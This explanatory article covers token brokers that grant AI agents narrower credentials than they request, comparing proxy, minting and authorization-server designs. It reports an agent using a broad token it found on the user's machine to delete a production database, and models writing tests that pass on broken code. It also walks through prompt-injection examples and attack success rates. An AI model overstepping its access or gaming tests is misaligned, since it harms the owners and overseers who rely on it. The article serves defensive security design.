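# Token brokers for AI agents: granting narrower permissions than the agent requests

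## Why agents hold more permission than their tasks need

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and makes calls to outside tools to carry out a task. To read a mailbox, query a database or change a file on someone else's server, the agent needs a credential that the server accepts. A token broker is an intermediary that receives the agent's access request and decides which credential, if any, the agent's calls will use. The broker may grant everything the agent requested, or it may grant less, such as read access when the agent requested read and write access. A reduced grant is called a downgrade.

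Suppose a developer keeps a software project in an online repository, where users file "issues" (bug reports, questions and feature requests). The developer tells an agent to summarise the open issues, and the agent's software requests read-write access to the repository. Summarising requires only reading, so a broker grants read-only access and the agent carries on with that. Ordinary defaults are enough to produce the oversized request, without a bug or an attacker.

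### From a tool call to a token

A language model on its own only produces output. To let it act, developers give it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema of the arguments it takes. To use a tool, the model emits a tool call, a structured request to run one operation on an outside service. Software around the model carries out the call and returns the result to the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that this result may influence what the model does next.

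Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting models to tools and data. MCP has a client on the agent's side and a server in front of each service. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes how the client fetches the server's list of tools, the model selects one, the client sends the call, and the server returns a result that the client passes to the model. For the developer's task, the call might name a tool for listing issues, with the repository and the status "open" as arguments. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that act on the world.

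An agent proves that it may make a call by presenting an access token. The usual system for issuing these tokens, OAuth, is older than today's agents. In *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, Hardt (2012) explains it with the example of a printing service that needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. Without OAuth, the customer has to give the printing service a password, which opens the whole account. OAuth replaces the password with a token that has a specific scope (a named permission) and lifetime. It defines four roles. The customer is the resource owner, the printing service is the client, and the photo site is the resource server. The fourth role is the authorization server, which obtains the customer's approval and issues the token.

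MCP reuses this arrangement. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the MCP client acts as the OAuth client, the MCP server acts as the resource server, and the client attaches its token to every HTTP request. If the token's scopes do not cover the operation, the server should return a 403 error that lists the required scopes. The token need not be passed to the model. All of this is optional, and it applies to servers reached over HTTP. Servers that communicate through standard input and output take their credentials from the environment, which in practice means whatever keys the user has left there.

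### Where the excess comes from

A customer who clicks "allow" to share photos with a printing service knows roughly what the service will do with them, but the user of an agent often doesn't know what the agent will do with its access. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe that an agent's plan is frequently incomplete when the user delegates authority, because the agent may find a resource or switch tools only after seeing some results. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, similarly contrasts OAuth's usual short interactions with agent tasks that run for a long time and need further privileges along the way. Users who want to avoid interruptions can approve more than the first step requires.

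The rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can also lead agents to request more permission than they need. A client should request the scopes that the server names for an operation, but if the server names none, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. MCP's *Security Best Practices* reasonably explains that a general-purpose client usually doesn't know enough to choose, so the authorization server and the user decide instead, the user at the consent screen. But the same document describes an attack in which a server publishes all its scopes, a client requests them all, and whoever steals the resulting token can reach files, databases and administrative functions.

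The protocol's remedy is for servers to publish only the minimum set of scopes needed for basic use, but whether they do depends on their developers. According to the February announcement of Model Context Protocol's *Tool Scopes Working Group Meeting* (2026), the specification at the time offered no guidance on how to define and manage scopes for tools, which left implementations to individual developers.

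The permissions a client requests also accumulate over a long task. After a refusal, the client can ask for more permission in a step-up request. This request should include the scopes the client requested before, so that it keeps any access it still needs. However, nothing in the procedure removes a scope once the work that required it is finished.

Agents also hold excess permission because the available scopes are coarse. Zhou and Zhang describe the scopes that MCP standardises as coarse-grained, in contrast to research systems that bind authority to specific operations. If a service offers only "read" and "read-write" for a whole repository, an agent that needs to label one issue must hold permission to alter everything else in the repository, however carefully the developer chose what to request.

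People also reuse keys to avoid the decision and consent screen that a new token requires. For example, someone makes a long-lived key for a script and saves it in a file, and months later a different program finds it.

### A deletion at PocketOS

An incident on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for running car-rental businesses, began with such a file. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, the coding agent Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database while working on a task in its staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing.

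Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It does not name the customer, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* links the account to this incident. The agent found a long-lived Railway token on the user's machine and sent one request to delete a storage volume. Railway's API accepted the token and ran the deletion at once, although the company's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. The backups also disappeared from view. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to requests like this one.

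The token was the broadest kind Railway offers and gave access to everything in the account, across every workspace. PocketOS had created it only to add and remove custom domain names, according to its founder (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Railway also offered narrower tokens, which a customer could limit to one project or one environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave "more access than the work required". The customer and the host each had reason to blame the other for the loss, so their agreement about the token is fairly persuasive.

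The PocketOS case supports brokers less clearly, because the agent found this token rather than receiving it for the task. A broker that issues narrow tokens gives little protection while a broad one sits in a file the agent can read, so it would have helped PocketOS only if the company had also removed the old key. But a token limited to the staging environment should have failed on a production volume regardless of how the agent got it.

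### Why the excess is worse in an agent

Railway's interface handled the agent's request exactly as it would have handled one from a deployment script. But a script with the same account-wide token would not have deleted the volume unless someone had written a line telling it to. Zhou and Zhang attribute this difference to how the sequence of calls is determined. In conventional systems, the possible sequences are fixed in code, and the logic that controls them is separate from untrusted data. An agent composes its sequence while it runs, from text that mixes instructions with outside material. Surplus permission in a script mostly goes unused until somebody steals the token or finds a bug, while a mistaken plan or a sentence in a document is enough to make an agent use it.

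In prompt injection, someone deliberately places text in material the agent reads to steer it away from its user's instructions. The developer's repository is exposed to this because strangers can usually file issues on a public project. Suppose a stranger files an issue that reads like a bug report but ends with an instruction to close all older issues as duplicates before writing any summary. The agent has to read the issue to summarise it. If the model treats the instruction as part of its task and the token permits writing, the agent will close the older issues.

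*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models with sandboxed tools, in which injected text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, of the sort a company might choose for high-volume work, attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for fifteen flagship models. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for gemini-3.1-pro-preview to 100% for gpt-4o-mini. In a separate paired comparison, glm-4.7's rate rose from 28% under a crude injection to 100% when the same request looked like part of the task. These figures count attempts, the averages come without confidence intervals, and the paired comparison rests on one author's set of single-turn scenarios. Even so, the rates are far too high for anyone to rely on the model alone to refuse.

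Computer security has called this kind of failure a confused deputy since well before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to that directory. The compiler also let users choose a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

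Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given write. No single line of its code was wrong. When the rules were patched, each new clause that allowed something opened a hole elsewhere, each restriction broke legitimate programs, and the requirements for opening a file eventually grew to fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. With these, debugging output could go only where the user was already entitled to send it.

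An agent is in a similar position to Hardy's compiler. Its token carries the developer's authority, but it takes instructions from both the developer and, in effect, whoever wrote the text it reads. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content causes the agent to act with the human user's authority. The Model Context Protocol guidance uses the term more narrowly, for a fault that lets an attacker exploit a user's earlier consent through a proxy server. Hardy could go through the places where the compiler wrote a file, but an agent's writes can't be listed in advance because the model decides on each one as it runs.

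Limits are easy to put in an agent's prompt, but a prompt doesn't enforce them. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) consider a user who gives an agent a credit card number and tells it to book a flight within a budget. The agent will stay within that budget only as long as the model behaves reliably and nobody manipulates it. They would rather have the booking service store the card and enforce an explicit spending limit. For the same reason, a read-only token is better than an instruction not to edit anything.

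### Exposing a tool and authorising a call

Two principles behind that preference come from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists design rules for secure systems. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Complete mediation means that the system must check every access to a protected object against the current permissions, even if the program passed an earlier check.

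Agents make both least privilege and complete mediation harder to apply. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent can choose among several plans for one goal, each needing different permissions, so there may be no single smallest set until it has chosen. For example, an agent asked to summarise a repository's issues can read them through the repository's interface and summarise them itself, or it can send them to an outside summarising service, which also requires permission to disclose them. On mediation, Surapani and colleagues argue for deciding whether to allow each tool call when the agent makes it, instead of trusting a broad credential that the agent received at the start.

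Common agent software does not decide by default whether a particular tool call should be allowed. Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes two controls that developers easily confuse: exposing a tool, which makes it available to the agent, and authorising a call, which determines whether that call, with its specific values, may go ahead for this user. The audit covered the public code of three widely used packages. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are frameworks for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to a payments company. The audit examined whether anything checks the argument values after the model emits a call and before the call takes effect, and blocks the call if the check fails.

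LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all limit which tools the model can use, but none checks whether a particular call should be allowed unless the developer adds that check. LangChain looks up the tool by the name the model supplied, generally confirms that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. LlamaIndex works in much the same way, and if the model calls a nonexistent tool, it returns a "not found" message to the model but raises no security alert. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer list the permitted actions and limit the scope of the underlying key, but within those limits it forwards the amount, customer and currency as the model supplied them.

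To show the risk of excess permission, Mellafe Zuvic built a mock merchant system in LangChain and gave it a preset call that changed the payout account to an attacker's. The account number was in the correct format, and the change went through. ScopeGate, a checking layer proposed in the same paper, blocked the same call because the account was not on a list the operator had approved.

The audit deserves some extra scrutiny because its author also offers a solution, but its central finding has independent support. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, reached the same conclusion about LangChain and LangGraph by a different method. The audit's other limits are narrower. It covered public client-side code, not the checks on Stripe's remote servers, and it describes defaults, which a careful developer can change.

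With those defaults, nothing on the agent's side checks a well-formed call against policy. Only the service's check remains, and if the service looks only at scopes, a bad call can do anything the token's scopes allow. This is the best reason to narrow the token. Narrower scopes don't prevent every bad call, because a scope generally names a kind of operation without restricting the amount or the recipient. A token that permits refunds will therefore usually permit a refund to the wrong person.

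The developer's case falls on the easier side of that line, because closing an issue requires write permission and the broker granted only read permission. When the stranger's note leads the model to try to close the older issues, the agent's software sends the call with its read-only token and the server refuses it, regardless of the model's output about duplicates. The note is still part of the model's input, so it may affect the summary that the developer reads.

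## Where the broker sits in the request path

The repository's server refused the call that the planted note prompted. But a broker can also sit between the agent and the server and refuse the call before it reaches the server. The broker's position determines who holds the powerful credential and how narrow a grant can be.

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) describes three ways for a broker to handle credentials. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardised OAuth. Drafts have no formal standing, and this one expired on 30 September 2026. The IETF lists only its first version, from March. A draft by Sweeney, current until January 2027, also aims to keep the underlying OAuth tokens away from agents. Hartman's three models are still a good guide because most systems that companies run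 today resemble one of them or combine two.

To compare them, suppose the developer's repository is on GitHub and the broker starts with a long-lived GitHub credential that can read and write.

### Adding the credential to every call

In Hartman's first model, the broker is a proxy, a server that relays traffic. The agent's software holds a session token that identifies it to the broker but that GitHub would not accept. To fetch the open issues, the software sends the broker a request with the session token attached. The broker checks the token and the request, adds the real GitHub credential and forwards the request to GitHub. GitHub receives an ordinary authenticated request and returns the issues to the broker, which relays them to the agent. The GitHub credential travels only between the broker and GitHub.

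If the planted note then leads the model to try to close an issue, that request also goes to the broker, which refuses it, so GitHub never receives it. The GitHub credential itself permits closing issues, so only the broker's rules enforce the downgrade. If those rules miss a way of closing issues, nothing else will block a request that uses it.

A refusal of this kind appears in the tutorial for OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in a sandbox (an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network). The user tells Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write a short script and push it to a GitHub repository. The user supplies a personal access token, but the push fails, and it would fail even with a broader token. As NVIDIA explains, the default policy permits only read access to GitHub, so the proxy denies the push before it reaches GitHub's server.

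A proxy has to read calls to filter them like this, but software normally encrypts its traffic all the way to GitHub. OpenShell can also keep credentials from the agent by putting a placeholder in the agent's environment. The proxy then replaces the placeholder with the real value in outgoing requests. NVIDIA notes that this works only if the proxy sees the HTTP request unencrypted. The operator of such a proxy can therefore also read the rest of the traffic, including private code.

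A major advantage of the proxy is that it needs no special support from the service. It works with services that issue only permanent keys, and it can restrict a call by anything visible in the request, such as the branch or the recipient of a payment. But Hartman points out that the proxy must parse the request format of every service it covers, and that each call takes two network hops.

OpenClaw, another program for running agents, has its gateway push code for remote agents. The gateway, which manages agent sessions, gives these agents no GitHub credential. To publish its work, an agent files a request that carries no authority over any repository. Once the gateway accepts the resulting files, it commits the changes, pushes the session's branch and opens a draft pull request (a proposal to merge the code), according to OpenClaw. An agent that has read a malicious note can still put bad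 code in the proposal, but it can't redirect the push.

### Minting a token for the agent

In Hartman's second model, which the draft recommends, the broker leaves the request path once it has issued a token. The agent's software asks the broker for access to the repository, and the broker decides to grant read-only access. The broker keeps its long-lived credential and uses it to obtain from GitHub a new, short-lived token that can only read that repository. It gives this token to the agent's software, which calls GitHub directly until the token expires.

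Hartman calls this minting and lists mechanisms for it at several large providers. For example, Amazon's cloud can issue temporary keys with a policy attached, and GitHub can issue short-lived tokens for selected repositories to an app that the owner has installed. Hartman has in mind lifetimes of seconds to minutes. In the draft's sample request, which is for posting a message to a chat channel, the requested lifetime is 60 seconds.

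With minting, GitHub itself refuses the request to close an issue, which never passes through the broker. The broker's records show that an agent obtained a read-only token for this repository, and when. The failed attempt appears only in whatever logs GitHub and the agent's software keep. Hartman recommends monitoring what agents do with their tokens, since even a short-lived one can cause significant damage, but the operator can't get that information from a broker that only mints tokens.

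The service also limits how narrow the token can be. If GitHub offers no permission for labelling issues that excludes closing them, the broker can't create one. A proxy could allow requests to label issues and block requests to close them.

Creddy, a tool that issues short-lived credentials to agents, can be set up for Claude Code with just a short wrapper script. The script fetches a scoped GitHub token from the Creddy server and puts it in an environment variable that Claude Code reads. Other programs the agent starts normally inherit that variable, so the token could leak, but a thief could use it only until it expires.

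In the model the draft recommends, the agent holds a minted token that GitHub accepts like any other, so the claim in Hartman's overview that the agent "never holds real credentials" is too strong. Hartman lists the token's presence in the agent's memory as a weakness. Hartman would also tie the token to a private key held by the agent's software, so that a copied token would be useless on its own.

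### Handing over the real key

Some services issue only long-lived keys and can't derive more limited ones from them. For these, Hartman describes a third model, in which the broker gives the agent the real key and immediately schedules it to be revoked when the task ends or at a set time. If GitHub worked like this, the agent would hold the read-write credential while it summarised the issues, and the planted note could succeed as easily as without a broker. The broker would have the service revoke the key afterwards, but if that failed, the key would stay valid indefinitely.

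This shortens the life of a permission without narrowing it. It helps with forgotten keys like the one the Cursor agent found at PocketOS, since a revoked key in an old file is harmless. It would not have helped if PocketOS had given the agent that key for the task, because the agent deleted the volume with a single request.

Handing over the key is the weakest model, according to Hartman, who reserves it for old services with no alternative. But Hartman also says the proxy works with any service, so there is nearly always an alternative. Handing over the key is attractive mainly because it is simple to build.

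### Letting the authorization server narrow the grant

A company may not need a separate broker, because an authorization server already decides what each token permits. Suppose the developer's repository is on the company's own servers instead of GitHub. The developer signs in through the company's identity provider, which handles staff logins, and the agent's software receives a token that represents the developer. The software presents this token to the authorization server and requests another for the repository. The server's policy gives this agent read access only, so the server issues a read-only token, which the software uses to call the repository directly. Nobody has to store a powerful repository key to create narrower tokens, although the server's own signing key is at least as valuable to a thief.

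The swap usually follows token exchange, an OAuth procedure for trading one token for another. Identity vendors have been adding it with agents in mind. Amazon's login service Cognito now lets an agent trade a user's token for one that covers a single downstream service, according to *Amazon Cognito Adds Token Exchange, So Agents Stop Forwarding User Tokens* (2026). FusionAuth added the same procedure in version 1.70 of its login software. In the tutorial in Ping Identity's *Identity for AI*, the authorization server issues tokens with reduced permissions that record the chain of delegation from user to agent, and a gateway in front of the MCP servers checks them.

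Some agents act for themselves rather than for a particular user, so they have no user token to exchange. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), an Internet-Draft with co-authors at Anthropic and OpenAI, proposes that the platform hosting the agent vouch for the agent's identity in a signed statement. The agent presents this statement to an outside service's authorization server, which sets the agent's access according to its own policy. An administrator has to configure trust only once for the platform, not for every agent.

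GitHub already narrows some tokens without a broker. The AI company Mistral has a coding product that connects to GitHub through an app. According to Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions*, the user's rights and the app's granted scopes both restrict the token the product uses on a user's behalf, and "the narrower of the two wins". If the app had only read access to issues, an agent using it could not close an issue, even for a user who owns the repository.

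An authorization server can narrow an agent's access to a service only if that service trusts its tokens. For example, a company's identity provider can't issue a GitHub token. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a way around this limit in which a gateway carries out a series of exchanges with the company's identity provider and the outside service's authorization server. The agent's software keeps using the company's ordinary single sign-on, but the outside service still has to take part.

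| Placement | What the agent holds | What the broker sees | Services it works with | How finely it can restrict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | A session token that only the broker accepts | Every call and response | Any service whose requests the proxy can read and interpret | By anything visible in the request |
| Minting | A short-lived token for the service | Requests for tokens | Services that can issue short-lived tokens | As finely as the service's tokens allow |
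| Delivery and revocation | The real long-lived key, until revocation | Requests for the key | Services whose keys the broker can revoke | Only by time |
| Authorization server | A reduced token for the service | Requests for tokens | Services that trust the server | As finely as the server's scopes and the service's checks allow |

Hartman prefers minting wherever a service supports it and treats the proxy as a fallback, largely because a proxy slows every call and can become a bottleneck. That ranking makes sense for protecting stored credentials at scale. For downgrading, the proxy is more useful than the ranking suggests, because services' own scopes are often too coarse for a minted token to match the permissions the task needs. A broker can also combine the two by minting a read-only token and keeping it at the proxy, so that a write request the proxy's rules fail to block still carries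 a token that can't write.

### Separating the decision from the credential

Hartman divides the broker into two components. The policy decision point decides whether to grant a request and how much of it to grant, and it has no access to credentials. The credential delivery point retrieves credentials and mints tokens, and it makes no policy decisions.

For the developer's task, the agent's software sends the decision point a signed form that gives the agent's identity, the service, the action, the requested scopes and the duration. The form also has a field for a reason, but Hartman forbids the decision point from considering it because a manipulated agent could write a persuasive one. The decision point compares the rest with its policy and the agent's past behaviour. It can approve the request, deny it or pass it to a person, and it can also reduce the scopes, as it does here by changing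 read-write to read-only.

The decision point then signs its decision, including the token's exact scope and lifetime, and sends it to the delivery point, which accepts nothing without that signature. The delivery point takes the GitHub credential from an encrypted vault, mints the read-only token, wipes its own copy of the credential and returns the token to the agent's software. A separate log records each step, and neither component can alter the log's entries. The agent can't renew an expired token and has to prove its identity again to get another.

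Separating the decision point from the delivery point protects the stored credentials if an attacker takes over the decision point, which has to process whatever agents send it. Hartman's claim that compromising one component "does not yield the other" is true of the keys themselves. But an attacker who controls the decision point could sign an approval for a read-write token and have it delivered to an agent that the attacker also controls. The delivery point would not block the token, because its role excludes policy decisions.

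Only the stored credential limits the damage in that case, since a token minted from it shouldn't be able to do more than the credential itself. A company whose agents only read a repository would therefore do better to store a read-only credential in the vault. The delivery point could also enforce its own fixed maximum, but that would break the strict division that Hartman wants.

Hartman also says that the same security properties apply at every scale, from a large company to a personal laptop. This is doubtful for the laptop, where the decision point and the delivery point run as separate processes on the same machine as the agent. An agent that can read its user's files may also be able to reach the vault's files. Separating the two components helps there only if something isolates the agent from both.

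### Anthropic's git proxy and Zalando's broker

Claude Code on the web, which Anthropic released in October 2025, runs each coding session on a virtual machine in the cloud. Git, the program that downloads and uploads versions of the code, runs on that machine with a credential that only Anthropic's proxy accepts. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the proxy verifies this credential and checks the operation itself, for example that a push goes to the configured branch. It then attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub. Anthropic says the user's GitHub credentials stay encrypted on its servers and never enter the virtual machine. The same service decides whether to allow a request and supplies the credential, whereas Hartman proposes separating these two tasks.

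The restrictions suit coding. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the agent can push only to the session's current working branch, while cloning, fetching and pull-request operations work normally. Requests to GitHub's API can reach only the repositories attached to the session, and others get a 403 error. The branch limit is narrower than the per-repository limit that Hartman lists for GitHub's short-lived tokens, and it protects the main version of the code from a confused agent. But branch and repository limits alone would not stop an agent from closing issues in an attached repository, so the developer with the planted note would need a further rule.

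The proxy also covers only GitHub. If the agent needs a key for another service, the user may be tempted to put it in an environment variable, which any command Claude runs can read. Anthropic tells users not to do this and acknowledges that cloud environments have no dedicated store for secrets. Traffic from MCP connectors is a partial exception, since it goes through Anthropic's servers and not the session's network. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a more general arrangement for a newer product, in which a firewall from the cloud company Vercel adds credentials at the sandbox's boundary.

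Zalando, an online fashion retailer, built its broker for agents that several people share. In *What I Learned Building an Identity Broker With Coding Agents*, Brennenstuhl (2026) explains that the quickest way to connect such an agent is to give it a robot account with a long-lived credential for each service. The agent then acts with the combined permissions of all its users, and nobody can tell which user made a request. If the developer shared a robot account with a colleague who administers the repository, a note in an issue could get the agent to use the administrator's rights while it was working for the developer.

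With Zalando's broker, each user grants an agent access to a service such as GitHub, choosing a set of permissions and, optionally, an expiry date. The user can revoke the grant at any time. The broker encrypts and stores the resulting GitHub token, and handles only grants and tokens. The agent's tool calls all pass through a separate gateway, as they would through a proxy. The gateway holds no permanent GitHub credential for the agent. To make a call, it exchanges the agent's own token for the GitHub token that matches that user and agent. The agent never receives the GitHub token.

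Brennenstuhl and a colleague, Magnus Jungsbluth, built the system with coding agents. They put the first MCP server behind it in March 2026, had their first users in April and published the code in September. Brennenstuhl admits that models in early 2026 regularly wrote test suites that passed even though the software was broken, which is a risk in a component that stores every user's tokens. The project then began to require an end-to-end test for every feature specification.

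A gateway can hide a token from the agent without reducing what the token permits. *Token Exchange*, from the agent gateway vendor Aklivity, gives a sample configuration in which the gateway swaps the agent's credential for a GitHub token. The gateway asks the user for consent the first time, then reuses the token until it expires. The sample requests GitHub's "repo" scope, which covers reading and writing in all the repositories the user can reach. If a developer copied the sample unchanged, the agent would never hold a GitHub token but could still close any issue the user could, unless another rule blocked the call.

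### Testing a vault that hides the key

Keeping credentials away from the model is useful in itself. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* that when a user pastes a key into a chat, copies can end up in the conversation history, logs, stored memories and generated code. NVIDIA's OpenShell tutorial has the user paste a GitHub token this way. Kenney and colleagues tested their employer's product, Corvic Security Vault, which is meant to make pasting keys unnecessary.

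The vault keeps a record, called a connector, for each outside service, with the service's address, the secret and the header the secret goes in. The model selects a connector by its identifier, and the agent's code sends a request without a credential. The platform adds the secret outside the code's environment, and only if the request is going to the connector's address. In Hartman's terms, this is a proxy.

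The researchers ran two experiments on 27 September 2026 in the platform's sandboxed Python environment. One used a GitHub connector, and the other used a connector for FRED, an economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They set the expected result of each probe in advance. Some probes searched for the secret in environment variables, twelve common file locations and the headers of a request before it left. Others called echo services, which send back whatever they receive, to check whether the platform attached the secret to requests for the wrong address. Two more tried the internal addresses from which programs on Amazon's and Google's clouds can often obtain credentials.

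A sandbox with no network connection would pass most of these probes, so the researchers also required an authenticated call to succeed. GitHub recognised the user even though the code supplied no credential. All 16 probes had the expected result. The sandbox's 20 environment variables contained nothing that looked like a secret, and the echo services returned no secrets. OpenAI's API reported missing authentication even while the GitHub connector was attached, so the platform had not sent the GitHub token there. The two cloud addresses did not respond within six seconds.

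The call to FRED failed because the vault was set to put the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the request's URL. The service returned a missing-key error. Kenney and colleagues scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure, so the security tally could be perfect even though this connector was broken. They present the failure as evidence that storing keys centrally doesn't guarantee a correct configuration. No successful call confirmed that the vault had attached the FRED secret to any request, so the secret's absence elsewhere is weaker evidence than it is for GitHub.

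Sixteen hand-picked probes check that the mechanism works, fairly convincingly for GitHub, but they can't show how well it withstands attack. The researchers did not test redirects or a connector whose destination had become hostile. Their probes followed a fixed list, and a model under prompt injection might try something that isn't on it. Kenney and colleagues say the most valuable extension of the work would be to run an established benchmark of such attacks.

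The paper uses expert judgment, not measurements, to score the risk from eight threats before and after adding the vault, on a scale with a maximum of 25. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt dropped from 25 to 4, and the score for prompt injection through outside text dropped from 25 to 12. The score for a connector with too much permission dropped only from 20 to 15, because the vault doesn't narrow the scopes of the credential it stores. If the developer's connector contained a read-write GitHub token, the vault would hide the token from the model but still attach it to the request that closes the older issues.

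## How a broker works out a smaller grant

Unlike Corvic's vault, a broker that downgrades requests has to work out which operations to leave out. It can do this by comparing four sets of operations:

- the operations the agent requested
- the ceiling, which is the most that policy ever allows this agent
- the operations the user has the right to perform
- the operations the task needs

The broker permits an operation only if it belongs to all four sets. With the symbol ∩ for the overlap (intersection) of sets, the rule is:

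permitted = requested ∩ ceiling ∩ user's rights ∩ task needs

Suppose the developer's repository belongs to a company that lets only administrators delete issues. Company policy allows this agent to read and label issues and to read the code and build logs. The developer tells the agent to summarise the open issues, and the agent's software requests read-write access to issues and code.

| Operation | Requested | Within the ceiling | Within the developer's rights | Needed for the summary | Permitted |
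|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List issues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read an issue and its comments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the code | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Label an issue | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Close an issue | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Delete an issue | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Read the build logs | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Here the task's needs alone would have produced the same grant, but the broker has to estimate those needs, for example from the user's instruction. The other three sets limit the damage if the estimate is wrong. If the broker wrongly decided that the summary required closing duplicates, the ceiling would still rule that out. If it wrongly included the build logs, they would stay out of the grant because the agent never requested them. The user's rights matter most when several people share an agent, because those rights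 stop each user from doing anything through the agent that they can't do directly.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) explains why a broker should use both a task estimate and a fixed ceiling. An agent's needs change as it works, so any single fixed grant will either block some step or permit more than most steps require. But those needs depend on the agent's own state and plan, so if the broker relied only on the estimate, an attacker who altered the agent's state could set the grant.

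### Intersection in existing services

Large cloud providers already apply parts of this rule. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a program can take on a role, which is a named set of permissions, and receive temporary credentials for it. The program can also pass a session policy, which limits the credentials to what both the role and the policy allow, so it can't add a permission that the role lacks. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* gives the example of a role that can list, fetch, store and delete files in one storage area. If the session policy omits deletion, the credentials can't be used to delete files.

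A broker could use the role as the upper limit and write the permissions the task needs into the session policy. It would have to apply the user's rights itself, because AWS ignores the policies attached to whoever requested the role. Microsoft does apply the user's rights when an application acts for a signed-in user. The application can do only what both it and the user are allowed to do, according to Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy*. An application with permission to update every profile in a company therefore doesn't let each employee edit everyone else's. Microsoft's rule doesn't take the task into account, though, so an administrator's agent could still edit every profile while working on something unrelated.

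Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much a task term adds. The dataset has 600 office tasks at a fictional company with six departments. Each task is labeled with the fewest permissions it needs from a list of 15. Noyan weighted the permissions by risk and compared each method with granting all 15. A ceiling for each department removed 27.9% of the weighted total. Adding a classifier that predicts each task's needs raised the reduction to 84.4%.

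That is a large gain, but the measure also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed. The classifier withheld at least one needed permission in 21 of the 100 test tasks. A company with narrower roles than Noyan's would also have tighter ceilings, so it would gain less from the task term.

Intersection also can't express a ban on combinations. A company might let an agent read customer records or email outsiders, but not do both in one task. Each operation passes the four tests separately, so the broker needs a further rule that applies to the whole grant. Noyan tested such rules and found that they added no measurable benefit when used with the classifier. With the classifier bypassed, the rules cut three departments' ceilings by 11.5–13.6% but blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Noyan concludes that these rules need finer permissions and should run while the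 agent works.

### Translating scope names into operations

Agents request scopes by name, so a simple broker might grant only the names that appear in both the request and the ceiling. Suppose the agent requests "read-write" and the ceiling is "read-only". No name appears in both, so the broker would grant nothing and the agent could not even list the issues, although "read-write" includes every operation that "read-only" allows.

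To avoid this, the broker needs a map from each scope to the operations it permits. It looks up both scopes and intersects their operations, which leaves all the reading operations.

Even when requests are more detailed, a broker still needs a map of which permissions include others. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* defines a format for clients to describe the access they want in structured fields, such as lists of actions and locations. Each service decides what its fields mean, so there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests, and the document advises against relying on simple comparison in most cases. In one of its examples, "write" access includes reading. A client with "write" access can therefore ask for a token limited to "read", but the server has to know that "write" includes "read" at that service.

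The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules address part of this problem by requiring servers to recognise that a broader scope implies narrower ones when they check whether a token is sufficient. That is enough when one scope includes the other, as "read-write" includes "read-only", but not when two scopes only partly overlap.

A scope's name can also mislead a broker about which operations the scope allows. For an agent that sorts messages under labels, a broker might pick Gmail's "gmail.labels" scope. According to Google's machine-readable file for Gmail, this scope lets an agent create, rename and delete labels but not attach them to messages, which requires "gmail.modify" or full mailbox access. The agent could still delete a label, which would remove it from every message that had it.

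A broker can build its map from files like this one. Google's *Use the Discovery API* describes the format, which lists an API's scopes. The Gmail file also lists the scopes that permit each operation. The table below covers six operations and four scopes. It is based on an older version of the file but is consistent with Google's current scope descriptions.

| Operation | gmail.readonly | gmail.compose | gmail.modify | Full mailbox |
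|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a message | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Create a draft | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send an email | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Label a message | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Move a message to the trash | No | No | Yes | Yes |
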